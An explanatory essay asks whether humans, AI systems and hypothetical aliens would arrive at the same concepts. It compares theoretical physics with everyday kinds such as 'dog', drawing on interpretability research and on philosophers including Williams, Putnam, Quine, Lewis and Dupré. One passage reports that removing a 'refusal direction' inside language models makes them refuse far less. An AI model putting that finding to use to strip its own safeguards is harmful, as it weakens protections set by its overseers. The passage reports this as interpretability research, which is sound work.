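# Would different minds arrive at the same concepts? Physical theory compared with everyday kinds

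## What the claim says and where it comes from

Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts. A mind here is any system that learns about its surroundings and uses what it learned, such as a person, an animal, an AI model or a hypothetical alien. The concepts in question include theoretical ones, such as force, field and electron, which get their meaning from a theory of how the world works. They also include everyday kinds, such as dog, tree and chair, which people use without scientific training. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog seems, at first sight, to have barely changed. People have drawn opposite conclusions from that contrast.

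### The argument for alien physics and familiar dogs

One of those conclusions comes from *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a human being's. An alien concept is, roughly, one that does not fit ordinary human ways of thinking. The essayist worries that engineers who want to look inside an AI system and check its reasoning will struggle if it reasons in exotic physics, much as a present-day physicist who arrived in the year 500 with some electronics would struggle to explain them to people there.

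The essayist expects alien concepts for three reasons. First, there may be many ways to divide up the same world, and the one a mind uses depends on its needs and how it is built, so what stands out to people might not stand out to a visitor from elsewhere. Second, better abstractions may be unfamiliar, in which case a system that has to answer difficult scientific questions will invent them because they work. Third, the truth itself may be strange, so that a mind moves further from human ideas as it models the world more accurately.

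The essayist admits that developing new concepts takes computing power, and that using them may take more. For example, classical mechanics is a better choice than quantum mechanics for predicting where a cannonball will land. But some advanced concepts make hard problems easy, and the extra computation matters less for a more capable system.

The essayist then judges each class of concept separately. Alien theoretical concepts are "very likely", because people keep replacing their own with more useful ones. Since the Greeks, the essayist remarks, we have "new representations for fundamental physics, not so much for dogs". The essayist thinks a drift towards alien versions is unlikely for concepts that apply directly to perceptible things, which include kinds such as tables and people, qualities such as round, and individuals such as this person. Other concepts are specialised, such as the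 pawn in chess, which would occur only to someone who had first set out to invent a game. An AGI would probably produce many of these for its own purposes.

The conclusion about theoretical concepts is based on the usefulness of unfamiliar abstractions and the possibility that the truth is strange, not on underdetermination. This matters because underdetermination would seem to first threaten the categories that serve human needs, and "dog" is more likely to be one of these than "electron".

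The claim about perceptual concepts is narrower than it looks. The essayist thinks that once a system can reliably identify the animals people call dogs, a more advanced successor probably won't identify them in some stranger way, because there may be no better way to predict which animals belong to the kind than to use the features people use. The essayist expressly does not claim that every design of mind will learn "dog" as people do. The argument is plausible, but it assumes the human category from the start. If the task is to predict which animals people call dogs, the features people use are bound to do well. The argument leaves open whether a system with other tasks would have any use for the category.

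The essay borrows a chart from Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes what is apparently the same chart, which shows how easily people can interpret AI models as the models grow stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Still stronger models become easier to interpret again. Olah had found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He conjectured that interpretability would fall one last time around human level, as concepts stay crisp but become alien. The essayist expects this last fall for concepts in physics but doubts it for everyday kinds such as dogs.

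### Concepts, representations and how a network learns them

A representation is an internal state of a cognitive system that stands for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one common view, in which beliefs are representations made up of more basic representations, called concepts. The belief that dogs bark and the belief that dogs bite both contain the concept of a dog. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one human being uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that test, the set of human concepts changes over time. A century ago nobody had the concept of a smartphone, and the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands.

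An ontology is the set of things and kinds of thing that a theory or a mind takes to exist. The UChicago XLab essay contrasts learning that Fido exists, which adds one dog, with coming to believe that there are no such things as dogs, which removes a kind. Only the second changes the ontology in the sense that matters here. A mind can also have more than one ontology. For example, a physicist may think in terms of quantum fields at work and tables and chairs at home.

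Structure is the pattern of relations among things, whatever the things are. If you turn a map of three towns upside down, each town moves but the distances between them stay the same. More exactly, two systems have the same structure if you can pair their elements one to one so that a relation holds among elements of one exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. In physics, equations capture structure. For everyday kinds, a table of similarities can capture it. The table might put dog close to wolf, further from cat and far from chair, but two people who agreed on all of it could still disagree about what a dog is.

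In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, a representation is a list of numbers. Take a network that sorts photographs. A photograph goes in as a list *x* of pixel brightnesses. The first layer of the network turns it into a new list,

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of adjustable numbers called weights, *b* is a further list of adjustable numbers, and *f* is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to *h*, and so on, until the last layer gives a probability for each label, such as "dog" or "cat".

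The weights start out random, so the network's first probabilities are useless. Training adjusts the weights using labelled photographs. If the network gives probability *p* to the correct label, its error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. For each weight *w*, the training program uses calculus to find ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. It then replaces *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size, and repeats this over many photographs. Language models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next piece of text instead of a label.

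Nobody tells the network which features of a dog to use. The lists in its middle layers come to carry whatever helped to reduce the loss, and people have to find out afterwards what that was. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of these discoveries. In Word2Vec, an early program that gave each word a list of numbers, the list for "king" minus the list for "man" plus the list for "woman" came out close to the list for "queen", so arithmetic on the lists captured a relation between meanings. Later researchers found a direction in the internal states of language models that went with refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse far less, and adding it made them refuse more. Experiments of this kind show that a representation affects what the system does, which a correlation alone would not show.

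### The opposite inference

The contrast between physics and dogs can also suggest the reverse of the essayist's conclusion. Dogs live on one planet, and people took an interest in them for human reasons. Gravity acts everywhere, and any mind that wants to predict the motion of planets must account for it. On this reasoning, different minds will share the concepts that correspond to physical structure, while "dog" is a local concept.

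*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay, comes close to this position. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both animals had to move fast through water. Squid, which have no spine, met the same demand with a very different shape. The author expects aliens who land on Earth to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causal structure, even if they share only our physics. If they also live at our scale and in similar surroundings, they should have concepts something like liquids, containers, paths and tools. The author expects aliens who have studied Earth or learned from human data to have the concepts of apples, chairs and money.

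Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gives an example closer to textbook physics than that list in a reply to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth is known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a wide variety of minds would settle on roughly the concepts that people use. Yudkowsky mostly doubts it, but it would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons matter for pure prediction of the natural world. He does not say whether he would expect the same for dogs. He expects less agreement about concepts bound up with action, and least about concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand".

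### Three senses of "converge"

Both inferences start from the same fact about physics and dogs, but they rely on different meanings of "converge." In convergence over time, the successive concepts of one tradition or learner get closer to a limit. In convergence across minds, separate cognitive systems end up with the same concept. Neither is the same as a match with present human concepts, in which a system ends up with the concept that people have now.

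| | Gravity | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence over time | Have theories of gravity, from the Greeks through Newton to Einstein, come closer to a limit? | Did the concept reach its limit long ago, or has nothing pressed it to move? |
| Convergence across minds | Would physicists on another planet arrive at the same theory? | Would a mind with other senses and needs put dogs together as one kind? |
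| Match with present human concepts | Does the system think of gravity as physicists now do? | Does the system count as dogs the animals that people count as dogs? |

Whether an alien concept matches the human one can depend on when they are compared. Suppose human physicists and the physicists of a distant species both begin with Newton's theory and both arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force: two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with strength *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant. In Einstein's, mass and energy curve spacetime, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows, with no gravitational force acting on it. The two species now agree with each other but not with Newton. If the aliens had already reached general relativity by 1700, their concept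 of gravity would have differed from the human one then but matched it by 1920, without having changed in between.

So advanced physics could stop matching present human concepts, as the UChicago XLab essayist predicts, and still be shared by advanced minds, as the opposite camp predicts. The two predictions about dogs are also compatible, because a system that has the concept of a dog may never find a reason to give it up, while a mind that has never encountered Earth's animals won't acquire it.

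Pierucci and colleagues point out that two AI models could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, so agreement between models does not guarantee a match with human concepts. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similar representations in more powerful models. This is evidence that the models agree with one another, but whether they agree with people needs a separate test. Different minds can also share everyday concepts that have no scientific theory behind them. According to *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many cultures arrived at something like "water" without any shared schooling. The people in those cultures were all humans who needed to drink water, which limits what the case can tell us about other minds.

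Even an apparent match between concepts may be shallow. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image classifiers that recognise apples in ordinary photographs but confidently label them as toasters once somebody has added noise that people barely notice. Such a classifier's labels match people's for nearly every apple it will encounter, even though the boundary of its apple category is different from theirs.

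When minds agree on concepts, we still need to explain why. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, separate two meanings of "natural": a category may be natural because of how the world is or because of how the mind is. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues for the second explanation, that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the systems that share them. The two species in the example might have agreed because spacetime is curved or because both had brains inclined toward geometry, and we could not tell which from their agreement alone.

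### Correction without a single endpoint

In an 1878 essay reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that the concept of force grew in the seventeenth century out of "the rude idea of a cause" and had improved constantly since. He said that we use it to account for changes of motion. When physicists replace a concept, then, it is a sign that they have a standard for correcting it. The everyday concept "dog" has changed little over a long time, which is harder to interpret. It may have been right from the start, or nobody may ever have held it to a standard that could correct it.

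Learners can correct themselves by the same standard and still reach different endpoints. Suppose a learner adjusts one number, *x*, to reduce the error *E* = (*x*² − 1)². If it starts at 2 and always moves downhill in small steps, it settles at 1. A second learner starts at −2 and settles at −1. Both improve at every step and end with no error, yet they disagree. In the terms above, they have converged over time but not across minds. If physics were like this, the human and alien traditions could each correct themselves indefinitely and never agree. The UChicago XLab essayist leaves room for something similar, allowing that talk of a "ground truth" for the universe may make no sense while some abstractions are still more useful than others.

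A tradition may also have no single endpoint. *An Ontology of Representations*, an online essay, links AI researchers' hopes for convergence to convergent realism, an older view in the philosophy of science. On that view, a determinate world exists independently of minds, scientific theories describe it approximately truly, and successive theories get closer to the truth. The essay's author doubts that these theories must end in one unified account. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the author holds that the passage from one to the next is sometimes a singular limit, where the mathematics changes character abruptly. The equation *εx*² + *x* − 1 = 0 is a simple example. It has two solutions for every positive *ε* but only one at *ε* = 0, because the other goes to infinity as *ε* approaches 0. If theories at different scales are related in this way, more data might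 produce a patchwork of theories, each good in its own domain, with no single ontology behind them.

The author grants that strong convergence may hold across the scales that matter to people, and does not offer this as a refutation. But the evidence for convergence includes agreement among AI models that learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. People relied on human theories to design the instruments that produce this data, so the models' agreement may reflect the world as people measure it.

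## Why physics might be the same for any investigator

Peirce, who saw steady improvement in the concept of force, wrote in an 1871 paper that everyone's opinions contain an accidental element, which comes from their circumstances and abilities, but that human opinion tends in the long run towards one definite form, the truth. As Cottingham recounts in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* (2025), the British philosopher Bernard Williams borrowed from Peirce when he argued that investigators of any kind could, in principle, share one description of the world.

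### The absolute conception

Williams first made the argument in a 1978 book on Descartes. He began with the ordinary assumption that what we know is there whether or not we know it. In Cottingham's example, the milk is in the fridge even if nobody opens the door. Suppose that two observers, A and B, both know something about the same world but represent it differently. In New Humanist's summary of the next step, we need a wider conception that contains A, B and their representations to explain how both representations can be of one reality. If that conception has peculiarities of its own, the same question arises and we need a still wider one. The series ends only with a conception that depends on no observer's peculiarities, which Williams called the absolute conception.

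The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who rejected the idea, explains it with a comparison from optics in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992). Elmer, on a hilltop, and Ermintrude, down below, look tiny to each other. We can work out how each looks to the other from the laws of optics and the sizes, shapes and positions of everything in the scene. Williams hoped that an ideal physics would explain descriptions that depend on human senses, such as descriptions of colour, in the same way.

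In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams answers a dilemma he found in Richard Rorty and others. If "the world" means the world as we already describe it, with its stars, grass and tables, it is trivial to say that the world shapes our beliefs. If it means the world before any description, we can say nothing about it. Williams replied that we can pick out which of our descriptions depend least on our own senses and interests. He thought these would certainly not include "green" and probably not "grass", and "dog" seems at least as likely to be excluded as "grass".

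In a review for the London Review of Books, Williams used the moon to illustrate the difference. We can describe it as a body with an uneven surface that reflects more sunlight in some places than in others. We can also say it looks like a man's face, or like your Uncle Henry. All three descriptions may be true, but each requires more familiarity with human life than the one before.

Williams wrote only that any investigators "might" arrive at the absolute conception, and he said expressly that his argument did not depend on whether they would. He argued that if scientists do converge, the best explanation may be that things are as they say, whereas he saw no hope of explaining agreement in ethics that way. He also did not rank universal concepts above local ones. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), he remarks that concepts we could share with very different investigators would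 be of little use for understanding ourselves.

### Putnam's objections

Putnam's main objection, in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (2001), concerns the word "converge". Two species converge on a belief only if both come to hold it, so to say that they have converged, we must be able to say what each of them believes. But Williams himself held that the contents of minds are never fully determinate, and that nobody could reduce meaning to the concepts of physics. Putnam connects this with an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine that no fact settles whether "Tabitha" refers to a particular cat or to the whole universe minus that cat, since a translator can make either reading work by adjusting everything else to match. If that is right, humans and aliens agree about physics only relative to some way of translating one into the other, so even the absolute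 conception depends on somebody's perspective.

Williams had already answered an earlier version of this objection. He replied that even if physics cannot include an account of meaning, it follows only that such an account lies outside the absolute conception, and he had never claimed otherwise. This did not satisfy Putnam, who took Williams to be promising a complete description of the world, including facts about meaning. *Is Knowledge What It Claims to Be?* (2013) defends something close to the absolute conception but drops Williams's view that philosophy can never escape its own perspective.

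The objection weakens Williams's larger system more than it weakens the claim about physics. If translation is indeterminate, it is equally indeterminate for "dog" and "electron", so the contrast between them remains.

Putnam also denied that colours belong only to our view of things. He adopted the philosopher Jonathan Westphal's account, in which a surface is green if it reflects little red light relative to light of other colours. This relation between the surface and light doesn't depend on people, so an alien without colour vision could measure it with an instrument. But the alien would have no particular reason to do so, because no basic law of physics concerns such surfaces. Other investigators may therefore never form the concept "green", even if grass really is green.

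His example of heat supports Williams more than he perhaps intended. What we call hot depends on our bodies and on what we are doing. Physicists replaced "hot" and "cold" with a numerical temperature, which a creature without skin could use and which has a place even in quantum field theory.

### From similarity to natural properties

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) gives a general account of how scientists make such replacements. It starts with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if somebody examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From this same evidence, someone who generalises from "green" expects an emerald first examined in 2101 to be green, while someone who generalises from "grue" expects it to be blue. Quine thought we prefer "green" because we are born with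 a sense of which things are alike. AI researchers would call this an inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

Similarity is hard to define in simpler terms. If we measure it by how many sets two things share, every pair is equally similar unless some sets count for more than others. Among *n* things, any two belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² sets, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in the set or out of it. Among a dog, a wolf and a chair, for example, the dog and the wolf share two sets, {dog, wolf} and {dog, wolf, chair}. The dog and the chair also share two.

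Quine answered that our standard of similarity changes as we learn. In the central passage, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection gave us a sense of similarity good enough for simple predictions. This sense develops as a person grows up, and eventually scientists adopt standards from their theories. For example, a marsupial mouse is more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo by the innate standard, but biologists group it with the kangaroo because they classify by ancestry.

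In the last stage, we no longer need similarity. At first, we call a lump of sugar soluble, even if it never goes near water, because it is like other lumps that dissolved. Once chemists can describe the structure that makes sugar dissolve, they can say that the lump has that structure, without comparing it to other lumps. Quine took this to be a mark of a mature science.

This account plausibly explains how a learner might leave its innate standards behind, but it gives us less reason to think that learners who start with different standards will end up in the same place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine saw science as an attempt to improve ordinary knowledge. An alien science would then presumably begin by improving whatever the aliens ordinarily knew. Knowledge can also be improved for different purposes. The philosopher Ian Hacking,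 in his own *Natural Kinds* (2007), notes that polymer science, cognitive psychology and forestry all have their kinds, and that philosophers tend to single out the ones Quine called cosmic.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, held in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that any set of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, but that the world itself makes a small minority of these properties perfectly natural. Things that share a perfectly natural property really are alike. Mass and charge are the usual candidates. Philosophers since Plato have spoken of carving nature at its joints, and *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* asks what the joints could be gaps between. Lewis's natural properties are one answer.

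Lewis argued that we need perfectly natural properties even to say what a law of nature is. He thought the laws are the regularities in the true system that best combines simplicity with strength (how informative it is). But for any theory, however long and ugly, we could invent a word *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. "Everything is *F*" would then be a very short sentence that implies the whole theory. Simplicity is therefore no use as a standard unless we restrict the vocabulary, and Lewis restricted it to words for perfectly natural properties. This favors the vocabulary of fundamental physics over words like "dog", whose definition in terms of mass, charge and the like would be enormously long.

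However, a learner cannot easily tell which vocabulary is privileged. Let "bleen" mean examined before 2100 and blue, or not examined before then and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as examined before 2100 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen, so "green" would seem contrived to them. Putnam argues more generally that any predicate can look simple or like a list of alternatives, depending on which terms we start from. He suspects that philosophers who think they have found the real divisions in nature may have found only the habits of their own language.

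Lewis's partial reply was that physicists discover laws and natural properties together, as a package. They accept a new property because it figures in simple and powerful laws. But two communities that started with different words might still assemble different packages. Lewis's theory is about what the world contains, and it doesn't explain how a search for it would go.

### Minsky's search through simple ideas

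Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that aliens will think enough like us for conversation, because all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials. They will therefore look first for ideas that need little of these resources, and he thought there were few such ideas to find.

Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to run all possible Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols according to a list of rules, starting with the shortest lists. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that any other way of counting must be so much more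 complicated that a searcher would find the ordinary way many times before finding another.

He added that no slightly altered arithmetic seems to serve the same purpose as the ordinary kind. If we try to leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and once we have repaired everything else we have only renamed the numbers. If we declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a shepherd who counted sheep with one would soon lose track of them.

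Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and arithmetic is the only case he worked out. He suspected that objects, causes and goals were similar. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of them, so a mind that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. This is a good reason to expect aliens to have some concept of an object, but it applies to everyday objects such as dogs as well as to those of physics.

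The argument also gets weaker as science advances. General relativity lies far beyond the first few thousand rule lists, and Minsky conceded that his reasoning might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, when it is still concerned with surviving and controlling its surroundings. Peirce expected investigators to agree in the long run, after they had removed their errors, whereas Minsky expected agreement near the beginning, before they had many options.

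### Other questions and other theories

The collection containing Minsky's essay also has a chapter on extraterrestrial science by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Rescher granted that aliens would live under the same laws of nature as we do, but denied that they would therefore have the same science, because a science depends on the investigators as well as the world. Aliens might use different mathematics, be interested in different subjects and classify phenomena differently. A species living in a dense ocean under permanent cloud, for instance, might know far more than we do about how liquids flow and have no astronomy.

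Defenders of a common physics can reply that the questions lead to each other. Anyone who studies liquids thoroughly enough will want to know what they consist of, and so will come to atoms. This happened on Earth, where chemists and students of heat came to atoms from different questions. But investigators can also stop before they reach atoms, because a theory of flow can be excellent for every practical purpose without mentioning them. The ocean species might have no use for atoms.

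In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking discussed a related dispute about whether human science could have developed differently. He drew on Andrew Pickering's history of particle physics, which presents the acceptance of quarks as the outcome of choices that physicists could have made otherwise. As Hacking describes the position, a believer in contingency accepts that experiments constrain theories and that present physics is successful, but claims that another physics, equally successful by its own standards, could have arisen without quarks or anything equivalent to them. Hacking himself was drawn to a middle view, that the world determines the answer once investigators ask a definite question, but that they might never have asked it.

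Physicists often respond by asking to see the rival theory. The request is reasonable, and nobody has met it for modern particle physics. But thousands of people worked for decades on the physics we have, with expensive machines built to test it, and nobody has put comparable effort into an alternative. The absence of a rival is therefore some evidence for inevitability, but weaker evidence than if many groups had worked in isolation and all arrived at quarks.

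The physicist Daniel Whiteson wrote the 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* with Andy Warner. In *Why aliens might not "speak physics" the same way we do*, the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel interviews Whiteson, who argues that human senses influence our theories even when we observe with instruments. Astronomers shift the colours of infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope so that people can see them, and physicists play gravitational waves as sound. We describe a photon as a wave or a particle because both are familiar, although neither quite fits.

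These examples give the argument only limited support. The coloured image is for viewing, but astronomers can test theories using the measured wavelengths, which an alien detector would also record.

Whiteson's other argument is that many theories can fit the same data. Suppose that measurements of a ball's height at 0, 1 and 2 seconds lie on a curve *h*(*t*). Then the curve

*h*(*t*) + *c* *t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)

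fits them just as well for any value of *c*, because the added term is zero at all three times. A measurement at 3 seconds would settle the value of *c*, but we could then multiply the extra term by (*t* − 3) and start again.

Siegel replied that aliens who could communicate across interstellar distances would at least have laws equivalent to ours. They might use a different mathematical formulation of the same theory, just as Heisenberg's matrices and Schrödinger's wave equation look very different but give the same quantum mechanics. Aliens might have no concept of force and still predict the same motions.

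The curves compete with *h*(*t*) only until somebody takes another measurement, and different formulations do not compete at all. Whiteson would need a theory that matches ours in every experiment and that nobody can translate into ours. He agreed that this was hard to imagine and said he was sceptical of it, but pointed out that nobody has proved it impossible. Siegel's reply also has a drawback, because aliens who share only the structure of our physics may not share the concepts of force and field. Structural realists, who think that structure is what science gets right, would be content with that.

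### From a neutral description to a shared one

Even if physicists find a description that mentions no observer, some capable observers might never arrive at it. The exact mass of a pebble on a beach doesn't depend on human senses or interests, yet nobody knows it because nobody has weighed the pebble. To arrive at the same physics as us, investigators must care about the subject, have the means to study it and be able to understand the result.

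Other investigators might not care about finding general laws. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone had a theory like Newton's, and they hunted, farmed and sailed without one. *Do aliens do physics?* (Whiteson, 2026) suggests that aliens might even develop technology without theoretical understanding. Minsky's essay contains a partial answer. By his reckoning, evolution took a trillion bird-years to produce flight without any theory, while human inventors took hundreds of person-years. A species without theory could perhaps build remarkable things, but only slowly. One that wanted to solve new problems quickly would have a motive to look for general laws, at least as far as the laws helped.

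An investigator's means of discovering physics depend partly on luck. Siegel admits that inhabitants of a cloudy planet might not make Newton's connection between falling objects and the motion of the heavens. Instruments can make up for much of this. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of ultraviolet light, which people cannot see but can detect with equipment. But a species must first suspect that there is something to detect, and it needs materials and enough surplus labour to build the detector.

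It is harder to judge whether every capable mind could grasp the result. Cottingham doubts that Williams was entitled to assume that even human beings could. Natural selection favors beliefs that help an animal survive, and Cottingham sees no principled link between having such beliefs and having a talent for abstract truth. He considers the reply that an animal's beliefs are connected, so an animal with too many false ones would soon be in trouble. That reply works better for beliefs about predators and cliffs than for beliefs about quantum fields.

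Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful. They distinguish having an accurate representation of something from understanding it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, although they probably can't picture one. Physicists likewise use curved spacetime to make satellite navigation work, although they can't imagine curved spacetime the way they imagine a falling apple. With writing, mathematics, computers and each other's help, people have gone well beyond what a single unaided brain could do, and aliens with similar aids might do the same.

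But the aids may also shape the theory. Boudry and colleagues report a conjecture by the philosopher Colin McGinn that people can understand things only by breaking them into elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. Much of physics has that form. If McGinn is right, the form might come from us, even in a theory whose equations don't refer to human beings. A mind that worked differently might then find another way to make the same predictions.

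Williams considered what we should think if extraterrestrials were doing well without quantum theory. If we could explain their theory in terms of ours, or they could explain ours in terms of theirs, we would understand what was going on. If neither side could, he thought we would be puzzled, and should be. He complained that, on Putnam's view, their having a different physics should surprise us no more than their having different food.

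## Whether categories such as dog depend on who is classifying

"Dog" may have no place in fundamental physics, but very different minds could still share the concept if dogs resemble one another enough to make the category worth having. Two dogs seem more alike than a dog and a chair, but explaining this likeness is surprisingly hard. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem which implies that counting shared properties will not explain it.

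### The ugly duckling theorem

Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it seems to make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. As we saw with a dog, a wolf and a chair, any two of three things share exactly two of the 2³ = 8 possible classes. Two more classes contain the dog but not the wolf, and another two contain the wolf but not the dog. If we measure resemblance by dividing the number of classes two things share by the number that contain at least one of them, the dog and the wolf score 2/6, or one third, and so do the dog and the chair.

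Nothing changes if we count descriptions instead of classes. The six ways a die can land allow 2⁶ = 64 descriptions, such as "lands on an even number" or "lands on one or six". Each result fits 32 of them and any two results share 16, so every pair again scores 16/48, or one third. The problem arises here with only 64 descriptions, so it doesn't require infinity, although philosophers often blame it on the infinitely many properties that ordinary things share.

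The tie breaks once some classes count for more than others. If {dog, wolf} has a weight of 10 and every other class has a weight of 1, the dog and the wolf share 11 units out of 15, while the dog and the chair share only 2. But if the dog and the chair are both brown, and we give the weight of 10 to {dog, chair} instead, then the dog and the chair are the similar pair. The arithmetic works equally well both ways, so the reason for preferring one set of weights has to come from either the world or whoever is classifying.

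Blumson tries several ways of throwing out most of the classes instead. If only completely specific descriptions count, no two different things have anything in common, and every pair scores zero. If we keep only the properties on Lewis's list, such as the mass and charge of particles, we lose most of the resemblances we care about, because dogs and wolves do not typically resemble each other in those respects. Blumson concludes that we should keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. This is reasonable, but it raises the question of who they are important to.

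Goodman's "grue" raises a similar problem for prediction, since the logic of the two words gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats both puzzles as one type of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in far more past predictions. This describes human practice well enough, but it gives two species with separate histories no reason to agree.

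Even a complete table of similarities might not settle the categories. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to recover qualities such as colours using only facts about which experiences are alike, by collecting the largest groups whose members all resemble one another. Goodman found cases where this fails. Suppose one bar is green and black, another black and red, and a third red and green. Any two share a colour, so Carnap's method puts all three in one group, although no colour occurs in all three. The table would look the same if all three bars were red. Two minds could therefore agree about every similarity and still disagree about what the similar things have in common.

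### Lilies, onions and rabies

John Dupré, a British philosopher of biology, accepts that organisms resemble one another in ways that matter, but thinks there are many such ways and that none is privileged. He defended this view, which he called promiscuous realism, in a 1981 article and later in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). One of his examples is the lily family, which in the botany of the time included onions and garlic. No florist would sell these as lilies, and being related does not make them interchangeable in cooking. Botanists have since moved both plants to the amaryllis family, which gave cooks no reason to change their own categories because those were never based on ancestry.

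The same animals can belong to several categories at once. A zoologist groups dogs with wolves and foxes, a shepherd groups a collie with other working animals, and a doctor worried about rabies groups dogs with bats. Facts about the animals support each grouping. A mind with no interest in sheep would lack the shepherd's category without being mistaken about anything. On Dupré's view, a category can be real even if other minds would never form it.

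But "dog" is a more informative category than "animal that can carry rabies". If you know that an animal is a dog, you can predict roughly how its skeleton fits together, how long its pregnancies last, what it can smell, what it can eat and which other animals it can breed with. You can predict little from knowing only that it can carry rabies, apart from how it might make you ill. Someone could start from this difference to argue that "dog" is not an arbitrary category.

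### What keeps the properties of dogs together

The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a kind such as a species is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He called this a homeostatic property cluster, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Dogs, for example, mate with other dogs, and their puppies inherit genes that build similar bodies. No single property is essential. A dog with three legs and no bark is still a dog, and there may be no definite answer to whether an animal that is half wolf is one. By contrast, no such mechanism links a brown dog to a brown chair, so studying the dog teaches us nothing about the chair.

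Boyd partly agreed with Dupré. He thought a kind is natural relative to a discipline, because each discipline needs categories that suit its own explanations. Cooks and botanists can therefore classify plants differently and both be right. But they cannot use just any category, because their predictions will fail if they rely on a cluster of properties that no causes hold together.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, distinguished kinds whose members are alike because of natural law, such as the chemical elements, from historical kinds, whose members are alike because they descend from the same originals or are copied from one another in similar surroundings. Dogs are a historical kind. So are chairs, because carpenters copy earlier chairs and the people who sit in them keep much the same shape. An exact duplicate of a dog that arose by chance on another planet would not be a dog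 in Millikan's sense, because its resemblance to our dogs would be a coincidence.

This comes close to the contrast between physics and dogs, but it does not make the category "dog" arbitrary. In both cases, an observer can learn something from one example and apply it to the next, but what they learn about electrons applies more widely. Studying an electron on Earth tells them about electrons in other galaxies, while studying a dog in Chile tells them about dogs in Norway but not about the animals of another planet.

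In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett imagined a picture of black and white bars with a few dots flipped at random. We could list the colour of every dot, or we could describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, Dennett argued, the pattern is real, whether or not anybody notices it.

Suppose an observer wants to record 20 yes-or-no features of each animal it meets, and about half of all animals have any given feature. Recording each feature separately takes 20 bits per animal. Now suppose there are 64 equally common kinds, and that knowing an animal's kind lets the observer predict each feature correctly 95% of the time. Naming the kind takes 6 bits and recording the exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per feature, for an average total of just under 12 bits. Using kinds therefore saves the observer about 8 bits per animal, whatever it wants the information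 for. But an observer who cares about only one feature, such as whether the animal is edible, can record it in one bit and would need six more to name the kind. With these figures, naming the kind saves bits only if the observer records at least nine features.

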